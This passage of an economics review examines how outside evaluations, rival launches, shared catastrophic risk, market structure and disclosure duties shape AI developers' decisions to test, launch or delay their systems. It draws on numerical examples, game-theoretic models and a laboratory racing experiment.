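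Crowding in, where outside evidence prompts developers to test, can also increase unsafe releases. With a fee of 0.5 and no outside evidence, developers shelve all 1,000 systems. If outsiders catch 30% of unsafe systems, developers test and release all 800 safe systems along with 28 unsafe ones. Society gains only if the benefits of the 800 outweigh the harm from the 28.

*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* uses data on offshore exploration to estimate how oil companies choose between drilling now and waiting to learn from competitors. By its estimates, removing the incentive to free-ride would raise the industry's surplus by 52%, and a perfect flow of information between companies would raise it by 24%. These figures cannot be applied to AI, because nobody has measured how much an evaluation of one system reveals about another. But they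 suggest that free-riding can be costly even when companies have much of their own money at stake.

### Tests that miss the same faults

Assuming that the two tests miss dangers independently is convenient but probably too generous. If the developer and the outsiders use the same published set of questions, or hire testers with the same training, they will tend to overlook the same dangers. In the extreme case, the better test catches everything the weaker one does. At the opposite extreme, each test could be strong where the other is weak, so that their misses overlap as little as possible.

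| How the misses are related | With a fee of 0.3, the developer tests if q is | With a fee of 0.5, the developer tests if q is |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests miss the same faults | below 0.63 | never tests |
| Misses are independent | below 0.79 | between 0.17 and 0.65 |
| Misses overlap as little as possible | below 0.83 | between 0.03 and 0.72 |

When the outside evaluation and the developer's test overlap completely, crowding in disappears, because a weaker outside evaluation finds nothing that the developer's test would miss and so cannot make a launch after a clean test any safer. Free-riding also starts earlier, because the developer's test adds less to what the outsiders find. An evaluator that looks for unusual dangers is therefore less likely to displace private testing than one that repeats the standard checks, even if both have the same detection rate.

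The developer also has to know about the overlap. If it wrongly believes the misses are independent, it will overestimate the strength of two clean results as evidence. With q = 0.7, it would estimate the remaining risk at 1.5%, but under complete overlap the risk is 4.8%, the same as after its own test alone.

### Evidence about a similar system

Outsiders may have evaluated an earlier version of the system or a rival's model built in much the same way. What the developer learns then depends on the risk correlation (ρ), which measures how far the safety of one system indicates the safety of the other. Choi and colleagues give the probability that both systems are unsafe as

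λ² + ρλ(1 − λ)

With a prior risk of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, there is a 12% chance that both systems are unsafe, an 8% chance that only the developer's is, and an 8% chance that only the other one is. Suppose outside evidence shows conclusively whether the other system is safe. If it is, the risk for the developer's own system falls to 8/80, or 10%, and the developer only breaks even by launching. The evidence is therefore worth nothing to a developer without its own test.

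It makes the developer's own test more valuable, raising the most the developer would pay for it from 0.44 to 0.58. With a fee of 0.3, the developer would skip its own test and rely on conclusive evidence about the other system only if the correlation were above about 0.74. If the correlation were below about 0.2, the evidence would not change any decision.

Evidence about another system can also raise false alarms. If the other system turns out to be unsafe, the developer's own is still safe with probability 40%. Choi and colleagues worked out when a clean result from the developer's own test outweighs such news, in the sense of leaving the risk below its prior level. This requires

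β > ρ / [λ + ρ(1 − λ)]

which is 0.83 in the example. The developer's test falls just short of this, and a clean result leaves a risk of 23%. The developer would shelve the system. A rival's launch is also evidence about a similar system, and the same calculation applies to it.

### Evidence that comes late or never

Harrison and Sunar (2015), in *Investment Timing with Incomplete Information and Multiple Means of Learning*, studied a firm that can choose among several ways of learning about a project, each with its own running cost and quality of information. If the firm does not discount the future, it should use the one with the lowest cost for the quality it provides, so a free source would always be the best choice. A firm that values later profits less may want to pay for information that settles the question sooner.

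Suppose that outsiders catch 90% of unsafe systems and the developer's own test costs 0.3. If the outside results are ready at the start of the second period, relying on them alone is worth 0.62, compared with 0.46 for also running the test. Now suppose the results arrive partway through the second period, and an accident costs the developer the full 9 no matter when it launches. Each tenth of the period spent waiting reduces expected profit by 0.08. A developer whose own test comes back clean can launch at the start of the period, which makes testing worth 0.14. Testing is therefore the better choice if the outside results arrive more than 60% of the way through the period.

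A developer has more reason to test when outside results arrive early enough for it to run its own test afterwards, because it can save the fee whenever outsiders have already found a fault. With a fee of 0.3, it tests until q reaches 0.83 rather than 0.79. With a fee of 0.5, it tests when q is between 0.13 and 0.70.

Outsiders may also never produce the evidence, because they run out of money, lose access to the system or decide to study something else. If they again catch 90% of unsafe systems but may not publish in time, relying on them is worth 0.62 times the chance that they do, because the developer would shelve the system without a result. With a fee of 0.3, testing is better if that chance is below about 47%.

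This calculation assumes that the developer knows whether outsiders have run the evaluation. If they publish only the faults they find, silence may mean that they found nothing or that nobody ran it. If the chance that they ran it is one half, the effective detection rate is only 0.45, and silence leaves a risk of 12%, which is too high for a launch. A developer with a fee of 0.3 would free-ride if outsiders announced clean results, but would test if they published only faults. Missing evidence is more dangerous when the prior risk is below 10%, because a developer that has waited without getting a result still expects to make money on its prior belief and will launch without evidence.

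### What waiting teaches

Waiting does not in itself give a firm evidence about safety, and much of what the firm learns in the meantime is unrelated to safety. Murto (2004), in *Valuing Options to Learn*, used an oil field to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The company can watch the oil price for free, but it cannot learn from the price how much oil is in the ground. To learn that, it must either pay for an exploratory well or develop the field.

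In Murto's numerical example, developing the field costs 1 and the exploratory well costs 0.1. The company should drill the well when the field's expected value reaches about 1.25. If it could not drill one, it should wait until the value reached 1.6 and then develop the field without knowing how much oil it held. The information is never worth more than about 0.19, so the company should never drill a well that costs more than that. The information is worth almost nothing when the oil price is so low that the company would not develop even a rich field soon, or so high that it would develop almost any field.

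Murto also found that a more volatile oil price makes the exploratory well less valuable, whereas uncertainty usually makes an option more valuable. Murto argues that when the market swings widely, investing at exactly the right time matters less, so information that helps with timing is worth less. By the same reasoning, a developer in a volatile market may have more reason to postpone its launch but less reason to pay for a test.

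A developer might also wait to learn what the rules will be. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which an investment costs 6, earns 1 in each of two periods and attracts a subsidy of either 8 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing immediately is worth zero. Waiting to see the subsidy is worth 1.5, so the investor waits, despite learning nothing about the project. A government that wants early investment has to narrow the gap between the possible subsidies, for instance by promising either 5 or 3. Uncertain safety rules could delay AI launches in the same way, without anyone learning more about the danger.

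A firm can sometimes learn what it needs to know by waiting. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (2025) models a project whose profits fluctuate around an unknown trend, which the firm gradually learns by watching. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024), the firm learns by doing, as when an energy company learns about the output and upkeep of wind turbines by building some.

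In a 2025 paper, Gans examined proposals to delay AI adoption until its harms are fully understood. According to Choi and colleagues, Gans found that the case for delay depends on how people learn about the harms and whether the harms can be reversed. For the system with a 15% risk, if conclusive evidence arrives during the first period, waiting is worth 0.85 and is the best choice whether or not a launch is reversible. If only a launch can reveal the danger, the developer should launch at once when it can withdraw the system, which makes launching worth 0.35. Otherwise, launching is worth −1.00, and the developer should shelve the system.

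Acemoglu and Lensman's theory of gradual adoption relies on learning by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in the *Online Appendix* to their study, set out the condition under which a social planner should let a sector of the economy adopt a new technology before any disaster has happened. The extra output today must exceed

m × a × f × (value if free to choose − value if stuck)

where m is the probability that the technology can cause a disaster at all, a is the rate at which such a disaster would arrive, and f is the probability that the sector could not go back to the old technology afterwards. The bracket compares the sector's future output if it can choose its technology after a disaster with its output if it is stuck with the new one.

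Each year without a disaster lowers m, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman show that gradual adoption remains best when sectors also differ in how productive the technology is and how hard it is to abandon.

Learning from the absence of disasters can be very slow, though. If the planner starts with m at 50% and a disaster, if possible, would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, m is still 38% after five years without a disaster. It takes 22 years to fall to 10%, which is longer than most developers could wait.

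Faster progress in the new technology can also be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector that cannot stop using it loses more when progress is fast. If the damage were fixed, faster progress would speed up adoption instead. They argue that many feared dangers of AI fit the first assumption better. That seems right for misuse and loss of control, where a more capable system can do more harm, but less so for faults like biased hiring decisions.

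In all these models, the evidence comes from outside or from use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a case in which delay helps only if the developer uses the extra time for safety research. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI systems more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to guarantee limits on both the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and how late any advance may arrive. Whether it can keep both guarantees depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

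Gan calibrated the model with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under this calibration, the final AI system would have about 57 times the allowed risk without new safety knowledge, so research must halve the risk nearly six times. This would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for all development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

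Gan proposes that the laboratory learn first, by putting all its computing power into safety research for a time and then repeating the development path it would otherwise have followed. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its total for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety research. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 21% more productive than the minimum that any plan requires. At that level of productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

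Learning first is not always best, because safety research may become more productive once there are more capable models to study, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. But later research does not reduce the dangers of earlier models, and a pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the risk limit. Gan's percentages depend on the forecasters' guesses and should not be taken as estimates. The reasoning is more reliable than the percentages, and it counts against free-riding, because a laboratory that paused without doing any safety research would be no safer when it resumed.

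## How rivals change the choice

A developer can learn from a rival's launch as well as from a public evaluation, but it may lose customers while it waits for the rival to launch. How many it loses depends on the first-mover advantage (k), the market share that an early entrant keeps after a rival follows.

### A rival's launch as evidence

Suppose two developers have built similar systems, each with a prior risk (λ) of 20%, and the risk correlation (ρ) is 0.8. If one launches and its system proves safe, the risk for the other falls to λ(1 − ρ), or 4%. A clean result from a test that catches half of all unsafe systems (β = 0.5) would lower the risk only to 11%. The test would have to catch 83% of unsafe systems to lower the risk as much as the rival's safe launch does.

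With a liability of 9, the developer breaks even at a risk of 10%. A clean result on its own test is therefore not enough to justify a launch, but the rival's success is enough, so the developer has little reason to pay for the test. If it enters with a quarter of the market, its expected payoff is 0.15 without the test and 0.195 with it, so it would pay at most 0.045. A developer with the whole market would pay up to 0.18 for the same information, since it would also bear four times the liability.

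If the rival's system turns out to be unsafe, the other developer would shelve its own even after a clean test, because the risk would still be 72%.

Choi and colleagues expect risks to be correlated because developers increasingly build on a small set of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. A flaw in one of these models can reappear in many products. But evidence about these risks exists only if somebody launches, so each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

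### Why two firms may both skip a perfect test

Choi and colleagues put two identical firms into the two-period setting of their single-developer model. A firm that waits in the first period runs the free test, whose result its rival cannot see. If the rival launched, the waiting firm also sees whether the rival's system was safe. When both firms are on the market and neither has a lead, they split it equally, so each earns 0.5 if its system is safe and loses L/2 if it is not. A firm that launched alone and proved safe keeps a share k of the market, greater than one half, when the other follows.

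An early entrant may keep its lead because it collects user data, because its own models help it build the next ones, or because customers find it hard to switch. The size of this advantage is uncertain. Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data may matter less where rivals can get similar data or where more data soon stops helping.

Below the break-even risk, both firms launch at once, and that also gives them the highest joint profit. Competition can distort the choice only at higher risks. Take a prior risk of 12%, a liability of 9, a correlation of 0.8, a first-mover share of 0.75 and two periods that count equally. Suppose also that the test is perfect. One firm's expected profit is then:

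| | Rival launches early | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Launch early | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Hold back and test | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Each firm earns more by launching early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch without testing and each expect a payoff of 0.35, although they would each expect 0.45 if both tested first. This race to the bottom happens even though the test is free and never wrong. A developer with no rival would use the same test at any risk above 10%.

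Two quantities determine the result. One is the expected profit from a single period on the market, E = (1 − λ) − λL, which is −0.20 here. The other is the gain from getting in first:

P = δ × (probability that both systems are safe) × (k − ½)

This is 0.21 in the example. Launching early changes a firm's expected profit by E + P if the rival holds back. If the rival launches too, the change is E/2 + P, because the two firms share the first-period loss.

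A higher correlation between the safety of the two systems makes a race more likely, because the extra market share has value only if both are safe. Otherwise there is no competition to win. Both are safe 86% of the time with a correlation of 0.8, and 77% of the time with no correlation. With no correlation, P falls to 0.19 and no longer outweighs the loss of 0.20, so a firm would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

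At a prior risk of 13%, trust matters even with the higher correlation. E is now −0.30 and P is still 0.21. Launching lowers a firm's expected payoff by 0.09 if the rival holds back but raises it by 0.06 if the rival launches. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Both firms can hold back and expect 0.45 each, or both can launch and expect 0.30 each. Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to the fear of missing out, since each firm launches only if it believes the other will.

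In this example, firms will race if the risk is between 10% and 12.1%, and may race out of fear if it is between 12.1% and 14.2%. Above 14.2%, each firm prefers to hold back regardless of what the other does.

### When nobody wants to go first

With imperfect tests, competition can also lead to too few early launches. The effect is easiest to see when the two systems must be either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), because one launch then shows both firms whether their systems are safe.

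Suppose the prior risk is 16% and each firm's test catches 75% of unsafe systems, with liability and first-mover share as before. A firm that launches alone expects to earn 0.03, while its rival, which watches and follows only if all goes well, expects to earn 0.21. If both hold back and rely on their tests, each expects about 0.11. Neither will go first, although together they would earn 0.24 if one did and only 0.21 if neither did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

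The table applies their formulas for perfect correlation to tests of different quality.

| Detection rate of each firm's test | An early launch maximises joint profit if risk is below | At least one firm is sure to launch early if risk is below | Fear of missing out can make both launch if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16.5% | 15.1% | no such case |
| 0.9 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 12.2% | 14.3% |

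With the weakest of these tests, firms launch too rarely when the risk is between 15.1% and 16.5%. With the other two, they race, launching early when they would do better to hold back together. For example, at a risk of 13%, both firms launch early if their tests catch less than 86% of unsafe systems. This maximises their joint profit because they learn more from launching than they would from the tests. If the tests catch between 86% and 93%, both firms still launch, although they would do better to hold back together. Above 93%, holding back becomes a stable outcome, but launching together is also stable.

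Better tests therefore do not steadily reduce racing. In this model, they never make a firm more eager to launch early, but at first they raise the value of joint restraint faster than they change what each firm does alone. They also weaken one reason to wait, which is to learn from a rival's launch. A firm with a good test of its own has little to learn that way, so when the rival launches, holding back only reduces the firm's market share.

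Competition makes the tests less useful too. If two firms share a flaw and each test catches it independently 75% of the time, both tests catch it only 56% of the time. In the other 44% of cases, at least one firm sees a clean result and launches. If only one launches, it gets the whole market and bears all the liability. In this model, a firm that has found the flaw gains nothing by warning the other.

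As prior risk rises, the distortion changes from racing to insufficient entry and then disappears. With perfect correlation and a liability of 9, some test qualities can lead to a race when prior risk is between 10% and 14.3%, and to insufficient entry when it is between 14.3% and 18.2%. Above that, no firm launches early, and none should if the goal is to maximize joint profit. Choi and colleagues found the same sequence for imperfect correlation, with changes at 60% and about 73% when k is 0.75. Those risks are so high because they assumed that an accident costs a firm no more than one period's profit, so the order is more informative than the percentages.

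In drawing these boundaries, they also assumed that firms settle on whichever stable outcome is better for both. If firms cannot count on each other to do so, fear of missing out can produce races in the middle range too. In an appendix, they let competition lower profits as well as divide the market. In the cases they checked where racing was already possible, lower profits widened the range of conditions in which firms were certain to race.

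All these comparisons use the firms' joint profit as the benchmark. Choi and colleagues show that if an accident would do enough harm to society, and the second period does not count for much more than the first, it is best for society that neither firm launches early. Entry that is too low for joint profit then does not hurt the public, because the firms' reluctance to go first protects people on whom the product would otherwise have been tested.

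### Waiting for others to experiment

Economists studied this kind of waiting long before they applied it to AI. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) modeled several investors who each have some private information about how good conditions are for investing. Each would like to see how many others invest before committing, but if all of them wait, nobody learns anything. In equilibrium they invest at a rate that leaves each one indifferent between acting and waiting, so information comes out slowly. Investment can stop for good even when the investors' combined information would have justified it.

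In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) model players who divide their time between a safe activity and a risky one of unknown quality, and who see each other's results. Only the player who experiments gives up returns from the safe activity, but everyone learns from the results, so the group experiments too little. Players stop experimenting at the point where a lone player would, although the group would gain if they continued longer.

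Neither model includes a first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues add one, and it discourages free-riding. With perfectly correlated risks, a liability of 9 and no first-mover advantage, a firm whose rival launches early would rather wait and watch at any risk above 10%. If the first firm to launch keeps the entire market, that threshold rises to 18%.

A firm may also wait without expecting to learn anything. Choi and colleagues point out that when the risks are unrelated and high, and going first brings no advantage, a rival that launches will probably have to withdraw, leaving the market to the firm that waited.

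A similar rival can lead a developer to skip its own safety testing in two opposite ways. The developer may launch untested to keep the rival from getting ahead, or it may wait for the rival to launch and use the result in place of its own test. Waiting works only if the rival is willing to launch first.

### Catastrophes that every developer bears

In the two-firm model, a developer bears losses only from accidents that its own system causes. This assumption is reasonable for bad medical advice or leaked customer data. But a catastrophe such as a loss of human control over AI would also harm a developer that had held back.

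Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examined this case for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The players may be companies or states. The model is a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to act and wants to act before the other. With the letters changed to match those used so far, the payoffs are

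value of leading = k(1 − λ)V − λR − I

value of following = (1 − k)(1 − λ)V − λR

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and R is the ruin cost, the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. A player that follows avoids paying I but still loses R if the leader's system fails.

To decide whether to lead or follow, a player subtracts the second value from the first. The term λR appears in both and cancels, so leading is better whenever

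V > I / [(2k − 1)(1 − λ)]

The ruin cost has no effect on this threshold. Yet it does affect whether leading is better than a world in which nobody launches, which is worth zero. That requires

V > (I + λR) / [k(1 − λ)]

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A player in that range prefers leading to following, even though it expects to lose by leading.

Suppose the leader takes everything (k = 1), the risk is 20%, deployment costs 10 and ruin costs each player 100. The suicide region then covers values of V from 12.5 to 37.5. If V is 30, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −20, so a player that is sure its rival will launch should launch first. If ruin costs 1,000, leading is worth −186 and following is worth −200. The difference is still 14, so the worse catastrophe does not deter the players, and the range in which they launch at an expected loss now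 extends up to 262.5.

Tan contrasts the AGI game with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive as long as the other side also holds back. The damage from a war then counts only against attacking, so greater damage makes an attack less attractive. In the AGI game, holding back gives no protection because the rival's launch is just as dangerous as one's own.

The two players' combined loss from ruin is also larger than either player's own loss. In the example where the loss from ruin is 100, a planner who counted both losses would want V to be at least 62.5 before launching. A player that launched as soon as it expected a profit for itself, at 37.5, would still launch too early.

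### How far the cancellation holds

The result depends partly on the size of the winner's prize. If the leader keeps only 75% of the value, the suicide region in the example runs from 25 to 50. At 60%, both thresholds are 62.5 and the region disappears. But with a ruin cost of 1,000, the region disappears only when the leader keeps about 51%, so a worse catastrophe requires more equal shares to remove it. Tan's proposed remedies, liability for the leader and a shared prize, work by changing these payoffs.

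The ruin cost cancels out only if both players' systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 25%. Launching first then avoids five percentage points of risk, which is worth 5 if the ruin cost is 100 and 50 if it is 1,000. With a ruin cost of 100, the lower threshold falls from 12.5 to about 6. With a ruin cost of 1,000, the developer would rather launch first even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium and sees it in the public statements of AI company leaders who justify taking part in the race on the grounds that they are more careful than their rivals.

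By the same arithmetic, a developer that believes its rival's risk is only 15% should lead only if V is above about 19, or above 75 with the higher ruin cost. Fear of catastrophe can therefore also restrain a developer, if it thinks its rival is more careful. Few would think so, but if two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, will not slow the race by itself, because it would raise the players' estimate of the ruin cost, which cancels out. But a disaster may also raise their estimate of the probability of failure, which does not cancel out. If that estimate rose from 20% to 60%, the lower threshold in the winner-takes-all example would double from 12.5 to 25. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' model, an accident at one firm can persuade the other to shelve a similar system.

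The most important assumption is that the rival will launch anyway. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint is stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan says the conclusions differ because the players in their model decide whether to race at all, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing.

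Tan's payoffs can produce either result, depending on what a player expects its rival to do. With V at 30 and a ruin cost of 100, a player that expects its rival to hold back forever can expect −6 from launching and zero from holding back, so it should hold back. If it expects its rival to launch at the same moment, with an even chance of being first, it can expect −13 from launching and −20 from holding back, so it should launch. It is therefore stable for both players to hold back or for both to launch, as with the fear of missing out at a 13% risk. In the winner-takes-all version, this is true throughout the suicide region.

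Which expectation is reasonable depends on how the race is likely to develop. Suppose both players think V will rise from 30 to 40 next year. Leading will then be worth 2, so each will want to launch even if the other would have held back. With an even chance of being first, a player that waits for next year expects −9, worse than the −6 from launching now, so expecting a race next year is enough to start one now.

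If V were never going to rise above 37.5, nobody would have a reason to go first and restraint could last. A higher ruin cost raises that threshold, so the size of the catastrophe still matters because it affects whether players expect V to exceed the threshold. Progress in safety could also help. If a year's delay halved the risk to 10%, waiting would be worth 3 on average. But each player would have to trust the other to wait the whole year, because one that launched slightly early would take the entire prize.

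*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also suggests that risks could make cooperation possible. Its last game adds dangers that accumulate over time, including misuse and the spread of the technology. Together, these models suggest that racing is not inevitable when a catastrophe would be shared, but that each player's choice then depends heavily on what it believes about the other.

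### The number of competitors

The players in Tan's model choose only when to launch. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also choose how careful to be. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe if it does.

They found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both the total effort put into speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. One explanation is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins. With two equal firms, a measure that cuts the risk from one firm's system by one percentage point has a one in two chance of being useful. With ten equal firms, the chance is one in ten. A firm that loses the race suffers just as much from a catastrophe but can do less to prevent it.

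The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win. The same logic applies in Tan's suicide region, but here the number of competitors helps determine whether firms reach it.

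More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated market.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a reason for a firm to slow down first. If it can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may gain. A promise alone would not be enough, since each firm would like the others to be cautious while it moved faster. By the same logic, self-interest could explain why some AI companies call for regulation while investing heavily in the race, since under a rule that binds everyone, no firm has to be careful alone.

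### A race in the laboratory

The models assume that players calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play such a game for money. They recruited participants online, had each one play a company in a technological race, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

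In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

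A winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player that lost the race faced no such risk. The danger was therefore private, as in Choi and colleagues' model, so the experiment does not test Tan's argument about shared ruin.

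The rules imply these average earnings for a player that makes the same choice in every round:

| Own choice and opponent's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who are always safe do much better than two who are always unsafe, and neither safe player would gain by switching to unsafe in every round. But a player can beat an always-safe opponent with a single unsafe choice. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who does this can expect about 99 units even at the highest maximum risk, compared with 59 for staying safe.

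From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict who would take risks in the race, but neither prediction was correct.

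The gap between the 10% group and the others is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The researchers found this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and it does not prove that participants were copying their opponents. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was about half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

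The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is more mixed. After a round in which both players had made safe choices, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe one. But participants who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, falling behind had no clear effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. When the maximum risk was low, the most successful strategy was to always be unsafe. At a maximum risk of 60%, it was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy.

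The experiment is a poor guide to how often AI companies would cut corners on safety, because its participants were strangers playing for a few pounds. A company has more time to think, more than one rival and far more to lose. The experiment is a better test of the assumption that a large enough private loss will make people careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to how participants behaved when they could win the whole prize by getting half a step ahead.

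## Why a developer may prefer not to know

Even a free safety test can leave a developer worse off, because courts, regulators, customers and rivals react to what the developer knows. Without those reactions, the test could do no harm, since the developer could ignore the result. Economists call deliberately avoiding such knowledge strategic ignorance.

The vague questionnaire from the earlier example was worth nothing, because the developer would launch whether the answer was a 9% risk or a 7% risk. Now suppose that a court would double the developer's liability from 9 to 18 if it later found the 9% answer in the files. Launching after that answer would lose 0.71 on average, so the developer would shelve the system and earn nothing. After the 7% answer, it would launch and earn 0.30 on average. The two answers average 0.15, compared with 0.20 without the questionnaire, so the developer would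 pay up to 0.05 to avoid the questionnaire.

A heavier penalty for knowingly launching an unsafe system doesn't discourage conclusive tests, because a developer that knows its system is unsafe would not launch it anyway. The penalty therefore mostly discourages tests with ambiguous results.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Customers also react to what a developer publishes or withholds. Suppose three developers have tested their systems and found risks of 5%, 20% and 35%. Customers know that all three have results but can't see them. If all three stay silent, customers assume each has the average risk of 20%, so the developer with the 5% result gains by publishing it. The average for the other two is now 27.5%, so the developer with the 20% result publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last developer's risk is 35%. Economists call this unravelling.

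Customers are especially suspicious of silence when a test is free, because the developer has no obvious excuse for not running it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied costless testing in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Suppose, for example, that customers pay a fixed price of 1 as long as they think the risk is at most 25%, and the prior risk is 20%. If the developer may keep its results secret, customers may take silence to mean a bad result and refuse to buy, in which case the developer has to test and publish.

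If the law requires the developer to publish every result, however, silence shows that it has not tested. Customers then put the risk at 20% and still buy. A clean test would bring no extra sales and a bad one would end them, so a developer that tested would expect to earn 0.8 instead of 1. It should therefore refuse even a free test. It can refuse without losing sales only because customers know it would have to publish a bad result.

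### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

When tests cost money, customers can't be sure whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this stops the unravelling, because firms with bad results can hide among firms that never tested.

A small example shows the effect on testing. A thousand developers each have a system with a 20% prior risk of being unsafe. Customers would pay 1 for a system they knew to be safe, nothing for one they knew to be unsafe, and 0.8 for one with a 20% risk. Selling a system costs 0.5, and the developer is not liable for harm. A perfect test costs 0.15 for half of the developers and 1 for the rest, who never use it.

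| | Duty to disclose | No duty |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a silent developer's system | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Expected profit with a test, before the fee | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Expected profit without a test | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Most a developer would pay for the test | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Developers that test | 0 | 500 |
| Unsafe systems sold | 200 | 200 |

Without the duty to disclose, 500 developers test, 400 of them publish a clean result, and 100 find a fault and say nothing. Those 100 sell their systems alongside the 500 untested ones, of which another 100 are unsafe, so a third of the systems sold without a published result are unsafe and their price falls to 0.67. Testing is worth more than it is under the duty because a developer can hide a bad result and because one without a good result to show gets a lower price. Polinsky and Shavell identified both effects.

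In the last row, dropping the duty leads to more testing but does not change which systems reach the market. The additional tests find 100 unsafe systems, but their developers sell them anyway, so the only difference to society is the 75 units spent on test fees.

Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994 had already observed that firms gather more information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell added that the extra information can make society better off, and gave one example where a duty to disclose raises welfare and one where it lowers it. In both examples, 90% of customers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, the product does harm of either 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half of the firms and 1 for the others. If the lower harm has an 80% chance, the firms with the cheaper test use it with or without the duty. The duty then only improves customers'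 choices, and welfare per product is 0.79 with the duty and 0.70 without it. If the lower harm has a 25% chance, the test is worth about 0.22 to a firm without the duty and about 0.18 with it. Since 0.18 is less than even the cheaper test costs, the duty stops all testing. Welfare is then 0.150 with the duty and 0.163 without it.

A duty to disclose, which some AI laws now impose, is therefore most likely to deter tests that were barely worth running. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the duty never leads a firm to refuse a free test, because the firm can use the result to set a better price, but the developer in the fixed-price example had no use for the result. The duty also works only if the authorities can find out who has tested. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a government can do this by compelling testimony and demanding documents, but that a private auditor could not certify that a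 firm is ignorant.

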